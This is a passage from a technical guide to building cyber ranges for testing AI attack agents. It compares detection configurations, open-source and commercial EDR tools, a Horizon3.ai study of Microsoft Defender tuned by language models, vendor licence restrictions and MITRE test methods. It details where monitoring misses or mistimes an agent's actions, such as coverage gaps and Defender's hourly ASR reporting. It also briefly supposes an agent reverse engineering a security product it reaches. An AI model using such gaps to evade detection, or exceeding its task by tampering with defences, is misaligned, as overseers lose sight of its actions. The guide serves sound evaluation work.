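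A more basic objection is that default settings apply only where a product is installed and working. They do not determine which machines have the product, whether the logs reach the SIEM, or whether an analyst reads the alerts, and the main failures in the cases above were of these kinds. A range with default EDR on every machine represents a company with excellent coverage that has never adjusted its rules. Such companies may exist, but the breach evidence does not suggest that they are typical.

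Default settings are a good starting point for comparing teams, but an evaluator should not present them as typical of a company's defences.

### Testing more than one configuration

No single configuration is known to be typical, so evaluators should test two or three and report the results of each. The following set covers most of the conditions in the published cases.

| Configuration | Machines covered | Settings | Response to alerts |
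|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor defaults | Every machine that the product supports | As supplied, with the version recorded | None, beyond anything the product does by default |
| Documented gaps | No EDR on older servers and no IDS in the outer network | Detect-only mode, with one important alert disabled | None, but the SIEM keeps the alerts |
| Well maintained | Every supported machine, with an IDS between parts of the network | Adjusted rules, with blocking switched on | A person or script acts within a stated time |

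The gaps in the second configuration come from CISA's critical infrastructure case. Taking them from a published case is better than inventing them, because readers can check the source and an evaluator cannot choose gaps that favour a particular result.

If no tool blocks anything, the evaluator can assess all three configurations from one run, recorded with full coverage, by removing the data that each weaker configuration would not have collected. In the earlier example, the attack had 50 relevant actions, of which the sensors recorded 45 and the rules raised alerts on 15. Suppose that EDR on two old servers was the only source for 10 of the recorded actions and 6 of those with alerts. Without it, the sensors would have recorded 35 actions (70%) and the rules would have raised alerts on 9 (18%). If the rule responsible for the alerts on 3 of those 9 actions were also disabled, alert coverage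 would fall to 12%.

This shortcut is approximate because an agent might behave differently on a server where it finds a security product, and because some products combine data from several machines before they raise an alert. A few real runs with the weaker configuration would show whether the calculated figures are close. The shortcut does not work when tools block attacks or isolate machines, because the agent's later actions then depend on what the tools did. The well-maintained configuration therefore needs its own runs.

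A cyber range also needs a realistic response time. The federal agency took 16 days to react after its first EDR alert. A typical Zero Energy run is far shorter than that, so the delay would have the same effect on an AI agent as no response. A team that checks its alerts once a day might also respond after the run had ended. An evaluator could test responses after 15 minutes, 4 hours and 12 hours, and report how far the agent had got by each point.

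Results from the network with the documented gaps should be kept separate from those from the well-maintained network. If an agent reaches its goal in 9 of 10 runs on the first and 1 of 10 on the second, the average of 50% doesn't describe its success rate on either. A company that knows which machines its sensors cover and how quickly its staff respond can compare itself with whichever network is closer to its own.

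## Choosing between open-source and commercial detection products

Open-source detection tools let anyone read the rule behind an alert and run the same version a year later. Commercial EDR is closer to what large companies use, but vendors keep much of their detection logic secret and can change it during a test.

### What the open-source tools do

A few free tools can provide most of the monitoring in a range:

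- Wazuh puts an agent on each computer and sends its events to a central server, which applies written rules and raises alerts. It does the work of a SIEM and part of the work of EDR.
- Sysmon can record details such as the full command that started a program. It raises no alerts.
- Suricata is an IDS that compares network traffic with a list of rules.
- Zeek also reads network traffic, but its main output is a record of every connection, suspicious or not.
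- Velociraptor lets an investigator search many computers at once for files, processes and other traces of an attack.
- Security Onion packages several tools, including Suricata and Zeek, with screens for searching the results.

Sysmon is only partly open source, because Microsoft publishes the code of the Linux version but not of the Windows one.

A common setup runs Sysmon and a Wazuh agent on every Windows computer, while Suricata and Zeek read a copy of the network traffic. Once installed, all four tools can run inside the range without an outside connection.

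The main advantage of open-source tools is that the operator can find out why an alert did or didn't appear. If an AI agent creates an administrator account and Wazuh raises no alert, the evaluator can open the rule, compare its condition with the stored events and see whether the event was missing, the condition was wrong or an exception applied. In its account of its cloud staging test, AISI doesn't explain why the basic alerting system did or didn't raise an alert.

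Prinos and Brush describe Wazuh and Velociraptor as rule-based, operator-driven tools. Wazuh can run a script when a rule matches, for example to block an address. The operator chooses both the rule and the script, so if something stops the attack, the evaluator knows which instruction did it.

Many teams start from Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free, deliberately vulnerable set of Windows networks from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The blogger noloseconseguridad found that GOAD's only defensive monitoring was logs from Winlogbeat, a program that forwards Windows events, and set out to add more. enonethreezed's *Wazuh Profile* describes a fuller installation of two domains, workstations and a web server, with a Wazuh agent on all eight virtual machines. Wazuh's own guide to detecting Active Directory attacks dates from version 4.3, so teams with a newer version should check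 that the examples still work.

*DreadGOAD* is a heavily modified version of GOAD from Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for attack and defence. Its full network has five machines in three domains, with more than 50 intentional vulnerabilities. Optional extensions install Wazuh or ELK (Elastic's tools for collecting and searching logs). The licence lets other teams use, change and share the code.

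DreadGOAD can also generate variants of a network with different computer and account names but the same attack paths. A language model may have been trained on a public walkthrough of GOAD, and new names make it harder for the model to reproduce those steps. Variants can test the detection rules as well. If the same scripted attack raises an alert on the original network but not on the variant, the rule or one of its exceptions probably depends on a name rather than behaviour.

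Researchers who pit AI attackers against AI defenders have mostly used open-source tools. Dreadnode used them in Ares, its system of attacking and defending agents. Prinos and Brush also cite *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), in which one language model strengthens a network with open-source tools while another attacks it.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on how well the evaluator chooses the rules, and a reader can judge that only if the evaluator publishes them.

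### What commercial EDR adds

A commercial product also collects events and applies rules, but the vendor writes most of the rules. The product adds machine-learning models, some running on the computer and others on the vendor's servers. Many products also respond to attacks automatically.

The Automated Investigation and Response (AIR) feature in Microsoft Defender XDR can stop an account from opening files or running commands on other machines. According to Prinos and Brush, the operator can choose how much AIR does automatically and exempt particular accounts, but cannot see why it restricted one account and not another.

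Commercial products are worth the trouble because so many companies rely on them. Prinos and Brush put the combined enterprise market share of six leading vendors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Sophos, at 57.7%. An evaluator who wants to know whether such companies would notice an AI agent has good reason to test one of these products. Market share figures do not cover how companies configure the products, though, which mattered a great deal in the breach cases.

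It is less clear that commercial products detect more. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) tested eleven commercial EDR products against four attack scenarios. Prinos and Brush report that, in those tests, most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. These results are dated, since vendors have had five years to change the products.

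Results were much better in a later test, SE Labs' *Enterprise Advanced Security Detection Comparison* (2024), where all five products detected some part of every targeted attack. CrowdStrike Falcon and Symantec's product scored 100% for detection accuracy. Open EDR, whose source code is public, scored 88%, the same as Malwarebytes EDR and well above Bitdefender's 59%. Open EDR also scored 96% for its handling of legitimate files, the same as Bitdefender.

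The two tests used different attacks and scoring, so comparing them does not show how much EDR improved in three years. The 2024 scores are too old to guide a product choice, but they show that an evaluator can't infer a product's detection rate from whether it is open-source or commercial.

Evaluators using a range can record separately whether a product blocked an attack automatically or gave staff enough information to act, because a result of "detected" alone doesn't distinguish the two. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response Test* (2025) recorded results this way when it put 12 products through 50 attack scenarios with three phases each. An unblocked attack continued to the next phase.

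### What telemetry rankings measure

The EDR Telemetry Project is a public comparison of the types of events that EDR products record. Prinos and Brush explain that the project runs controlled actions and records the raw telemetry, always using the products' default settings.

The project's data do not represent a product's ability to detect or prevent a threat, according to the project description as copied by Ecosyste.ms. The project also leaves out add-on modules, so a product with optional sensors may record more than its score indicates.

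Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project*, a critical article from 2026, also objects that a product can earn full marks for an event that exists somewhere in the vendor's systems even if the customer cannot write a rule for it. Magonia says that one highly ranked product, which it does not name, gives analysts only five usable types of event. The article also quotes several online discussions in which people recommended products based on the scores. Its author has a running dispute with the project's creator, so the specific claims need checking, but the distinction between collected and usable events is sound.

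The distinction matters in a range because an evaluator can't apply a new rule to old telemetry that only the vendor can search.

Vendors have an interest in overstating the ranking's importance. When the project published its first macOS results in March 2026, Phorion's *#1 in the EDR Telemetry Project* reported that the company had more than twice the points of its closest competitor, but added that high scores matter only if they lead to real detection.

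The project is useful for making a shortlist. An evaluator who needs a record of every change to the Windows registry can use the comparison to rule out products that do not collect this data by default. The evaluator should then confirm on a test machine that the events arrive and that a rule can use them.

Sysmon can fill some of the gaps. In Anvilogic's *What Your EDR Doesn’t See...Kostas Drops Receipts from the Telemetry Trenches*, one of the project's founders calls Sysmon a supplement to EDR, not a replacement, because EDR now includes memory analysis, complex detection steps and automatic response. Despite the dispute, Magonia agrees that security teams routinely use Sysmon to make up for missing EDR telemetry.

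### Elastic as a middle option

Elastic combines a SIEM with an EDR component called Elastic Defend. Palmer and Chen, whose guide Elastic published, describe a library of about 1,500 ready-made detection rules. Anyone can read the rules' logic and suggest changes. Elastic Defend also uses machine learning to recognise malicious programs and ransomware, but these models have no written conditions for an evaluator to read. Elastic's rule-based alerts are therefore as transparent as Wazuh's, while its machine-learning alerts are closer to those of a commercial EDR.

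A large rule library still leaves work for the operator. Palmer and Chen list the rule they expect to detect each of seven steps in an example attack on GOAD and a Linux server. They label two of the seven rules as custom, one for password guessing and one for suspicious requests for access to a service. An evaluator who used only ready-made rules might get fewer alerts from the same attack.

They also install Elastic Defend on the Kali machine that launches the attack, and note that real defenders could not do this. The extra sensor helps reconstruct a run, but the evaluator has to exclude its alerts from the count because a real company would never receive them.

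Elastic has free and paid tiers. An evaluator should check Elastic's current subscription list to confirm which tier includes each protection, and publish the tier with the results, because a second team using the same version on a lower tier could get fewer alerts. Palmer and Chen send their data to Elastic's cloud service and say that this enables its most advanced AI features, so a copy run entirely inside the range may behave differently.

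| | Open-source tools | Elastic | Commercial EDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No licence fee, but more work for staff | Free and paid tiers | A paid licence, sometimes at a specific tier |
| Transparency | Anyone can read the rules and most of the code | Anyone can read the rules, but not how the models decide | The operator sees settings and results, but little of the logic |
| Repeatability | The operator decides when to update | The operator controls the rules, but a cloud service can change | The vendor can change the product's behaviour during a test |
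| Resemblance to large companies' defences | Weakest | In between | Strongest |

Prinos and Brush acknowledge that cost keeps commercial tools out of much research. The version of Defender they used required a Microsoft 365 E5 licence. They also left out one of its blocking modes because controlling it automatically required a further E5 licence for Intune, Microsoft's device management service. A limited budget can therefore restrict which defences an evaluator can test.

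### The Horizon3.ai test of Microsoft Defender

Prinos and Brush's June 2026 study provides detailed evidence of what happens when researchers use a commercial EDR, Defender, as a measuring instrument. They set out to compare AI defenders, but most of their findings concern the EDR.

Researchers at Horizon3.ai extended GOAD to eight machines in Microsoft's cloud: three domain controllers, three other Windows servers, a workstation and a Linux computer. They attacked it with NodeZero, the company's automated penetration tester. Each penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses, took about one to two hours.

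Between attacks, a language model read the results and chose new Defender settings. One arm of the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other used Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model for security work. The two arms formed four pairs, and each pair shared a baseline attack, run before either model had changed anything. There were 20 attacks in total, 4 baselines and 16 later ones.

The models could choose from 26 policies, but in six of the eight trials they chose the same three. Two were attack surface reduction (ASR) rules, each of which blocks a behaviour common in attacks. The third protects the part of Windows that stores credentials. Prinos and Brush left AIR at its default setting, fully automatic. They switched off cloud-delivered protection, in which Defender queries Microsoft's servers, because Microsoft could change it during the test.

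The 20 attacks produced 2,388 attacker events and about 207,000 records labeled "defensive alerts" in the study. That is more than 10,000 per attack on a network of eight machines, so the total probably includes many ordinary records that no analyst would receive as an alert.

The study's detection rates, which range from 86% to 100%, do not measure the share of the attacker's actions that Defender detected. One of the baselines has 3,479 events in the denominator, more than NodeZero generated in all 20 attacks, so the denominator must include other records.

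### Blocks that appear at the wrong time

Defender's search service reports attack surface reduction (ASR) events at most once an hour for each process, with the time of the first occurrence. If a rule blocks the same process at 10:05, 10:20 and 10:50, the evaluator sees only one event, at 10:05. A search for a block close to the attacker's action at 10:50 will therefore find nothing.

Prinos and Brush examined two attack surface reduction (ASR) rules. The first protects LSASS, a Windows process that holds credentials in memory. NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials, and the rule fired 55 times (15%). The second blocks commands sent through PsExec or WMI, two ways of running programs on another computer. There were 66 such actions, and the rule fired 47 times (71%).

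Neither rule logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching action. The median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes.

The credential rule mostly reacted to normal Windows activity, so the 15% figure is not a detection rate. Prinos and Brush give two different breakdowns of what triggered the rule. In one, svchost.exe, which runs many ordinary Windows services, caused 38 of the 55 events (69%), Microsoft's cloud agents caused 4 (7%), and other programs caused the rest. In the other, svchost.exe caused 89% and the cloud agents 11%, which leaves none for other programs.

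The difference matters because the first breakdown includes cmd.exe and powershell.exe, which both administrators and attackers use. The rule might have caught NodeZero a few times under the first breakdown and not at all under the second. Most of the 55 events were false alarms under both.

Hourly reporting may not explain the whole delay for the PsExec and WMI rule. Prinos and Brush say that Defender reports once an hour for each process ID, the number Windows gives to a running process. They also say that each NodeZero command started a new process, which should have had its own ID and a correctly timed event. If Microsoft groups events by program name instead, hourly reporting could explain the delay. An evaluator can test this by triggering the rule twice in an hour from separate processes of the same program and counting the events.

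Some blocks were missing from Defender's records. NodeZero recorded 15 cases in which its program reached the target but something stopped it from running. Defender logged a block on the same machine within five minutes in 13 of those cases but not in the other two, so Prinos and Brush conclude that it failed to record 13% of the interventions. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%. The figure also depends on NodeZero having correctly identified Defender as the cause.

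The hourly limit itself is better supported, since Prinos and Brush take it from Microsoft's documentation. It would affect a range with an AI agent in the same way. If an evaluator matches the agent's log to ASR events within a short time window, a working rule could look useless, so the evaluator needs to know how often each type of event can appear.

### Who blocked the attacks

Prinos and Brush separated blocks made by the ASR rules the models had chosen from blocks made by AIR, Microsoft's automatic layer. The table gives the numbers for the 16 attacks that followed the baselines.

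| Pair | Claude arm, rules | Claude arm, automatic | Cisco arm, rules | Cisco arm, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 794 | 12 | 607 |
| 2 | 5 | 762 | 3 | 1,563 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 926 |
| Total | 30 | 1,594 | 21 | 3,113 |
| Share of blocks | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Almost all of the thousands of blocks came from a layer that the language models could not configure, so a researcher who looked only at the totals might have credited the models by mistake.

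The shares of 1.8% and 0.7% probably understate what the rules did. Defender reports ASR events at most once an hour, but it reports AIR's blocks without this limit. AIR also restricted essentially one account, the one NodeZero used to get its first foothold. After that, each further attempt with that account could add another block, so a single decision by AIR may have led to hundreds of blocks.

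The conclusion would hold even if the rules had blocked ten times as much as Defender reported, because their share would still have been only about 16% in the Claude arm and 6% in the Cisco arm.

The totals also hide large differences between the pairs. In the last two pairs, the rules accounted for 22% of the blocks in the Claude arm but still less than 1% in the Cisco arm. The zero in pair 4 occurred because Cisco's model switched on no ASR rules in that trial. The models used only a few of the available policies, so a company that had configured Defender thoroughly might have seen its rules block more.

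The two layers mostly deal with different behaviour. The chosen ASR rules cover credential theft and remote commands, while AIR mainly reacted to movement between machines and data collection. An agent that relied more on one kind of behaviour would produce a different split of blocks between the layers. Evaluators should report each layer's blocks separately, as Prinos and Brush recommend, and add the number of accounts or machines that the automatic layer restricted.

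### A ninefold change in two days

Prinos and Brush report that AIR made 111 blocks in the baseline attack on 18 May and 991 in the one on 20 May, although the lab was the same and no selectable policies were on in either attack. They conclude that AIR's behaviour changed without any action on their part.

The change has more than one possible explanation. If Microsoft's software alone caused it, a comparison between two AI agents tested two days apart would be worthless.

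One problem was a build-up of old alerts, which had spoiled several early trials. Prinos and Brush began a full clean-up between runs only after pair 2, and they credit it for the drop in baselines to 2 blocks in pair 3 and 71 in pair 4.

The order of the attacks is also unclear. The study's results table lists 991 blocks for the pair 1 baseline and 111 for the pair 2 baseline. If the researchers ran the pairs in order, the number of blocks fell, which contradicts the dates in the text and would be hard to explain by a steady buildup of alerts.

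Pair 4 is better evidence that AIR varied. The clean-up was in place by then and Cisco's model had left the policies off, yet automatic blocks rose from 71 in the baseline to 924 in the next attack. Leftover state could still have contributed, because the clean-up script could not release restricted accounts. Someone had to release them by hand in Defender's web portal, and a missed account would have kept producing blocks.

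NodeZero also adds variation because it does not always choose the same route or reuse credentials in the same way. It may have tried the restricted account more often in some attacks. AIR also began to report new kinds of block during the study, possibly because Microsoft added them or because the restricted account tried a different type of connection for the first time.

The study shows that the number of automatic blocks can change greatly between attacks on the same lab, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from Microsoft. To separate the causes, an evaluator could repeat the same scripted attack several times, releasing every account and clearing every alert before each run. If the count stayed stable for several days and then jumped, a change by Microsoft would be the most likely explanation.

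Horizon3.ai also benefits commercially if customers believe they need attack tests to find out what their EDR missed, which is a reason to want someone independent to repeat the work. Prinos and Brush do, however, publish figures that let readers question their conclusions.

The study also didn't use a frontier language model as its attacker. An AI agent might try more varied routes, repeat failed commands or use other accounts, any of which could change the number of blocks. The study covered only one lab, one attacker and one EDR product, so its figures can't be taken as typical of other ranges.

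### Matching the products to the question

Open-source tools are the best place to start for most ranges. The evaluator can use them to check whether the sensors work, and can correct the detection rules without waiting for a vendor. The evaluator needs commercial EDR when making claims about companies that use it.

| Question | Products | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the agent's actions leave a record? | Open-source tools | Nothing blocks the agent |
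| Does a new AI model trigger more alerts than an older one? | Open-source tools | The same versions and rules for both models |
| Can another team reproduce the result? | Open-source tools, or Elastic | Published rules and, for Elastic, the subscription tier |
| Would a widely used product raise an alert? | Commercial EDR | Detect-only mode, with the product, settings and dates reported |
| Would automatic response stop the agent? | Commercial EDR | Blocking switched on, several runs, and a full clean-up before each |
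| What does the commercial product notice that open rules miss? | Both in the same run | Detect-only mode |

Running both open-source and commercial products is most useful when the evaluator needs a realistic result and also wants to understand it. Installing two full EDR products on one computer rarely makes sense because they may interfere with each other. It is better to add Sysmon and network sensors to a machine that already has the commercial product, and send their events to an open SIEM.

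Suppose an agent performs 50 relevant actions. The open rules raise alerts on 15 of them and the commercial product on 20, including 12 that the open rules also detect. Together they detect 23 actions (46%). The 8 actions that only the commercial product detected are the most useful to examine. For each one, the evaluator can check whether the open tools lacked a rule or never recorded the event.

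An evaluator can fairly compare commercial and open-source tools on the same attack run only if the commercial product is in detect-only mode. If it blocks the attack, the open-source tools have no later steps to detect. The evaluator should test blocking in separate runs.

A team that can afford only a few runs with commercial EDR can use open tools for the rest. It should spread the commercial runs over several days, because Defender's results varied so much within two days. It also needs to read the contract before buying, because some vendors limit testing or the publication of results.

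## Licence terms and agreements with security vendors

Security vendors write their standard contracts for customers who want to protect their own computers. An evaluator wants to attack a network that the product is monitoring and then publish what the product detected. Many standard contracts forbid at least part of this, so the evaluator usually needs the vendor's written permission before the first run.

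### What the standard contracts forbid

The standard contracts of four vendors restrict the publication of test results. CrowdStrike forbids customers to "publish any performance data", although they may compare its products with others for their own internal use. SentinelOne's *Solutions Addendum* (version of 14 May 2026) forbids disclosing "any performance information or analysis" to any third party, so a testing company could not send its results even privately to the AI developer that hired it.

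Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) bars customers from disclosing or publishing "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests", including tests that a contractor runs for them. Trellix's *End User License Agreement*, dated August 2026, has a similar ban but exempts customers who have Trellix's "prior written permission".

These bans probably cover more than product rankings. If an evaluator writes that a product raised alerts on 20 of an agent's 50 actions, that is information about the product's performance, even if the evaluator only meant to describe the agent.

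| Contract | Permitted purpose | Attack tests | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, undated | The customer's own information security | No "stress tests" or competitive benchmarking | Forbidden |
| SentinelOne, May 2026 | Internal business and security operations | Only together with SentinelOne, by a customer considering a subscription | Forbidden, including private disclosure |
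| Palo Alto Networks, February 2025 | Internal use; for cloud services, securing the customer's infrastructure | No general ban, but no interference with the cloud services | Forbidden |
| Trellix, August 2026 | The customer's internal business operations | No general ban among the usage restrictions | Only with written permission |

CrowdStrike's terms may be old, because they still refer to the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. An evaluator should ask for the current contract.

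Licence limits on permitted use can rule out a test even if the results are never published. CrowdStrike excludes any use for the benefit of another organisation or for developing a product or service. The first exclusion would cover a company that tests models for AI developers, and the second arguably covers an AI developer that tests its own unreleased model. Palo Alto Networks licenses its cloud services for securing the customer's infrastructure, and it is doubtful whether a simulated company counts as such infrastructure.

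The only exception to SentinelOne's rule on attack tests is for legitimate testing by a customer considering a subscription, so an organisation that has already subscribed seems to have no right to test how well the product works.

All four vendors also ban reverse engineering. An AI agent might do this without being told to, for example by examining the security product's files on a computer it has reached. The contracts do not cover this case, but the evaluator started the agent and would probably be held responsible.

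Some licence terms restrict how an evaluator can build the range. Trellix forbids running its software in a cloud environment unless the customer's licence specifically allows it. Prinos and Brush built their lab in Microsoft's cloud, so a team that copied their design with Trellix's product would need a licence that allows cloud use.

The number of licences depends on each order, so the vendor's quote will show any minimum purchase. CrowdStrike defines endpoints to include virtual machine images and containers. If an evaluator rebuilds a range of 20 machines for each of 10 runs, the vendor's system might register 200 endpoints, although only 20 run at once. Palo Alto Networks reserves the right to charge for use above the purchased amount, normally at its current list price. An evaluator should ask in advance how the vendor counts rebuilt machines.

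### What a breach could cost

CrowdStrike can suspend a customer's access immediately for breaking its usage restrictions. A suspension partway through a series of runs could leave some AI models tested with the product and others without it.

Breaking the usage restrictions can also cost a customer more than the licence itself. SentinelOne's master agreement of 8 October 2026 generally limits each side's liability to six months of fees, but this limit does not apply if the customer breaks those restrictions. Palo Alto Networks makes a similar exception to its own limit, which is the greater of $1 million and the amount the customer paid.

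The restrictions in the CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks contracts, including the ban on publication, continue after the agreement ends, so cancelling the subscription does not remove them.

Whether a court would enforce such a ban may depend on where the evaluator is based. A British customer's dispute with Palo Alto Networks would go to the courts in London under English law, while SentinelOne requires disputes to go to courts in California. CrowdStrike sends most disputes with European customers to arbitration in London.

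Legal advice could start with two earlier conflicts. New York sued the software company Network Associates over a ban on reviews, and a court decided the case in 2003. The testing company NSS Labs later had disputes with CrowdStrike and with AMTSO, an industry body that publishes a standard for testing security products. An evaluator's lawyer should read the decisions and any public settlement terms before relying on them, because a ruling on one contract may not apply to another, and a settlement binds only the companies that agreed to it.

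### Who owns the alerts

An evaluator may want to publish the alerts from a run so that others can check the analysis or learn to recognise AI attackers. Whether that is allowed depends on who has rights to the data.

CrowdStrike treats data from the customer's computers as the customer's confidential information, but treats data that its products generate, such as detections, as part of its product. An evaluator might therefore be free to share the event that recorded a new account but not the alert about it. CrowdStrike makes a large exception for data about commands, processes and network activity, which it does not treat as the customer's if it contains nothing that identifies the customer or any person.

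SentinelOne claims more. It reserves all rights to what it calls system data, which includes detections and telemetry.

These rights also matter to anyone who wants to train an AI model on the output. SentinelOne forbids any use of its platform to build a competing product, and Trellix has a similar rule. A model trained on a vendor's alerts to recognise attacks could well count as a competing product. A team that wants to train a model should use records from open-source sensors or get the vendor's explicit permission.

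The vendors, by contrast, keep broad rights to use the data they collect from customers. CrowdStrike uses it to develop its products. Palo Alto Networks may use logs, telemetry and potentially malicious files for product development and threat research. It promises not to train generative AI on customer data or on system data that identifies the customer, but it may still train on other system data.

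For most companies this exchange is reasonable, because data from an attack on one customer can help the vendor protect the rest. In a cyber range, it can interfere with the measurement. The vendor may use telemetry it receives from the first few runs to improve its detection, so models tested later would face a better defence. The telemetry could also reveal confidential information, such as an unreleased AI model's abilities or a software vulnerability the model has just discovered.

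### Ways to obtain a product

An ordinary purchase gives the evaluator the most control over the configuration. The evaluator also installs the product and usually sees the results first, but all the restrictions above apply. The renewal date matters if a team needs the product for only one project. SentinelOne renews subscriptions automatically unless the customer gives 30 days' notice, and a customer that neither gives notice nor places a new order pays 120% of the previous price.

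A free trial costs less but leaves little time for testing. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks normally allow 30 days. At 15.4 hours each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, ten consecutive runs would take 6.4 days. Testing three configurations this way would take 19 days, leaving 11 for installing the product, checking it and cleaning up between runs. CrowdStrike agrees the length of each trial with the customer, but either side can end it at any time. Only the customer's employees may take part.

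The rules on publication still apply during a trial. SentinelOne also expects the customer to discuss the results with it, so the vendor learns how its product performed even if the results aren't published.

Some vendors offer licences for laboratories or research. Palo Alto Networks has a laboratory licence that customers may not use to protect real systems. The company's ban on publishing tests still applies under this licence. A research licence is useful to an evaluator mainly if it replaces the standard restrictions as well as lowering the price.

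The vendor can also donate a product for an exercise or run a joint study with the evaluator. In a joint study, the two sides can negotiate every condition, including who writes the report. Public agreements on cyber ranges between security vendors and AI developers or government institutes are hard to find, so evaluators have few examples to follow.

| Route | Who configures the product | Who sees the results first | Can the vendor block publication? |
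|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | The evaluator | The evaluator, although a cloud product also sends data to the vendor | Yes, under the four standard contracts |
| Trial | The evaluator, perhaps with the vendor's help | The evaluator, who may have to discuss them with the vendor | Yes, and it may be able to end the trial early |
| Research licence | Usually the evaluator | Usually the evaluator | Yes, unless the licence removes the ban |
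| Donated exercise licence | Often the vendor | The participants, and the vendor if it runs the system | Depends on the agreement |
| Joint study | Whoever the agreement names | Usually both sides | Depends on the agreement |

### Elastic's work in two defence exercises

Elastic has supplied its products for four years in a row to Defence Cyber Marvel, a UK military exercise in which defending teams protect simulated networks against attacking teams. The most recent exercise, in February 2026, involved more than 2,500 people from 29 countries and over 5,000 virtual systems (Garside, *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*).

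Elastic's engineers did much of the configuration. They gave each of about 40 defending teams a separate area in a shared SIEM, installed the company's ready-made detection rules and trained the teams that wanted help. They ran the endpoint protection in detect-only mode and switched off its in-memory threat detection, which Garside explains finds most of the attackers' remote-control programs and would have spoiled the exercise for them. Near the end, Elastic let the teams use the product's full protection, but by then the attackers had a strong foothold.

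These choices were sensible for training, but they would make the alerts a misleading measure of the product, because the teams used a deliberately weakened version of a commercial EDR for most of the exercise. Comparing the first and last days would also mix the effect of the new settings with any change in the attackers' behaviour.

Elastic prepared for the exercise by testing 6,000 computers in 50 separate areas. The engineers found that the standard setup tool would have put every computer's agent in the same default area, so they changed the tool. This fault might have mixed up the records of different networks, and an outside team could easily have missed it.

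The arrangement was different at Locked Shields, where the endpoint product blocked attacks. Elastic reports that the product collected every available type of event. The defending teams could change the ready-made detection rules, write their own and add exceptions for trusted users. Two teams with the same product could therefore have ended up with quite different defences.

Neither account includes the licence terms or indicates whether Elastic could stop a participant from publishing results. Elastic, writing about its own product, describes many attacks that its tools detected or blocked at Locked Shields but doesn't say how many they missed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate.

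### The vendor's help and the evaluator's independence

Expert help can prevent serious mistakes. For example, a Microsoft engineer might have warned Prinos and Brush about Defender's hourly reporting before their first run. A vendor can also reasonably object to a poor result if the evaluator installed its product badly.

A vendor's engineer who knows the attack path can write rules for exactly those steps, and the product will then look better than it is on a customer's network. The same concern applies to MITRE's product tests, in which vendors configure their own products.

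An evaluator can measure the effect by testing a second attack that the vendor has not seen. Suppose each attack has 50 relevant actions. In the first attack, the default settings raise alerts on 15 actions and the vendor's settings raise alerts on 30. In the second, the default settings again raise alerts on 15, but the vendor's settings do so on only 18. The improvement shrinks from 15 actions to 3, which suggests that most of it was specific to the first attack. If the vendor's settings had raised alerts on 29 actions in the second attack, the evaluator could be more confident that they would help real customers too.

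The vendor should finish its configuration before it learns the attack path, and the evaluator should save a copy and control any later changes.

Vendors also have an interest in how people judge AI models. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that tests should use realistic environments and telemetry from real attacks, and measure whether AI can help defenders investigate and respond. CrowdStrike also says that AI developers lack the threat data it gathers from its customers, and that it is well placed to define how AI should be measured.

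The argument for realistic telemetry is sound. But CrowdStrike also warns that benchmarks tend to reflect their creators' priorities, and that would apply to its own. If a vendor supplies the product, the data and the scoring method, outsiders need to be able to check the result. CrowdStrike's standard ban on publishing performance data makes this difficult.

### What to agree before the first run

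A friendly email from a salesperson is not enough to change a standard contract. SentinelOne accepts only a signed written agreement that refers to its master agreement and expressly replaces specific terms. CrowdStrike requires the written consent of both sides. The evaluator should therefore list each clause that would otherwise prevent the test, and settle the following points:

- The vendor allows AI agents to attack the range, including attempts to interfere with the security product. If an agent starts to take the product's software apart, the agreement should specify whether the evaluator must stop the run.
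- The evaluator may publish all results, good or bad. The vendor can have a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days, to point out factual errors and write a response, but it can't delay publication beyond that or veto it.
- The evaluator may share results privately with the AI developer, government bodies and other researchers who need them.
- One named side controls the configuration. Both sides keep a copy of the settings, and the published report describes any help from the vendor.
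- The evaluator may keep and publish the events and alerts after the licence ends, with confidential details removed. The agreement also specifies whether anyone may use them to train an AI model.
- The vendor may learn from the recorded attacks only after the last run, or not at all. If it cannot separate the range's data from its normal data collection, it says so before the test.
- The vendor treats any new vulnerability in the telemetry as confidential until the makers of the affected software have had time to fix it.
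- Rebuilt machines do not count as extra endpoints, and the licence lasts long enough to repeat runs that fail.
- The vendor may not suspend access because of activity that the agreement allows.
- The report discloses any payment, free licence or staff time from the vendor.

The rule on learning from attacks needs the most thought, because if an AI agent uses a method that no product detects, the vendor's other customers remain exposed until the vendor learns about it. One compromise is to give the vendor a full copy of the telemetry on a fixed date soon after the last run, but to report a discovery sooner if it is so dangerous that waiting would put real organisations at risk. If the evaluator uses this exception during the test, it should record the date and repeat some earlier runs, since the vendor may have changed the product in response.

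If a vendor refuses to give up its veto over publication, the evaluator can still use the product privately if the contract permits, for example to find gaps in the range's open-source sensors. For results that others need to verify, the evaluator should choose a product whose licence allows publication.

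## How MITRE tests endpoint products with their vendors

In the ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE runs a scripted attack against each participating vendor's product in a simulated company network and publishes what the product detected. Several large vendors have volunteered for this public test, although their standard licences forbid customers to publish test results. AI evaluators can reuse much of the method, but not the way MITRE calculates coverage.

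### How a round works

MITRE has run the tests since 2018, usually once a year. MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, published by the MITRE foundation that ran them at the time, divides each round into design, execution and release. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, describes the design work in more detail. Together they give this sequence:

1. MITRE chooses a real criminal or espionage group and studies its malware and past attacks.
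2. Its engineers write an emulation plan, which is a script of attack steps based on what the group is known to do. Each step consists of several sub-steps, or single actions such as creating an account. The engineers also build the network and the attack tools.
3. The vendor gets access to the network, then installs and configures its product.
4. MITRE runs the script.
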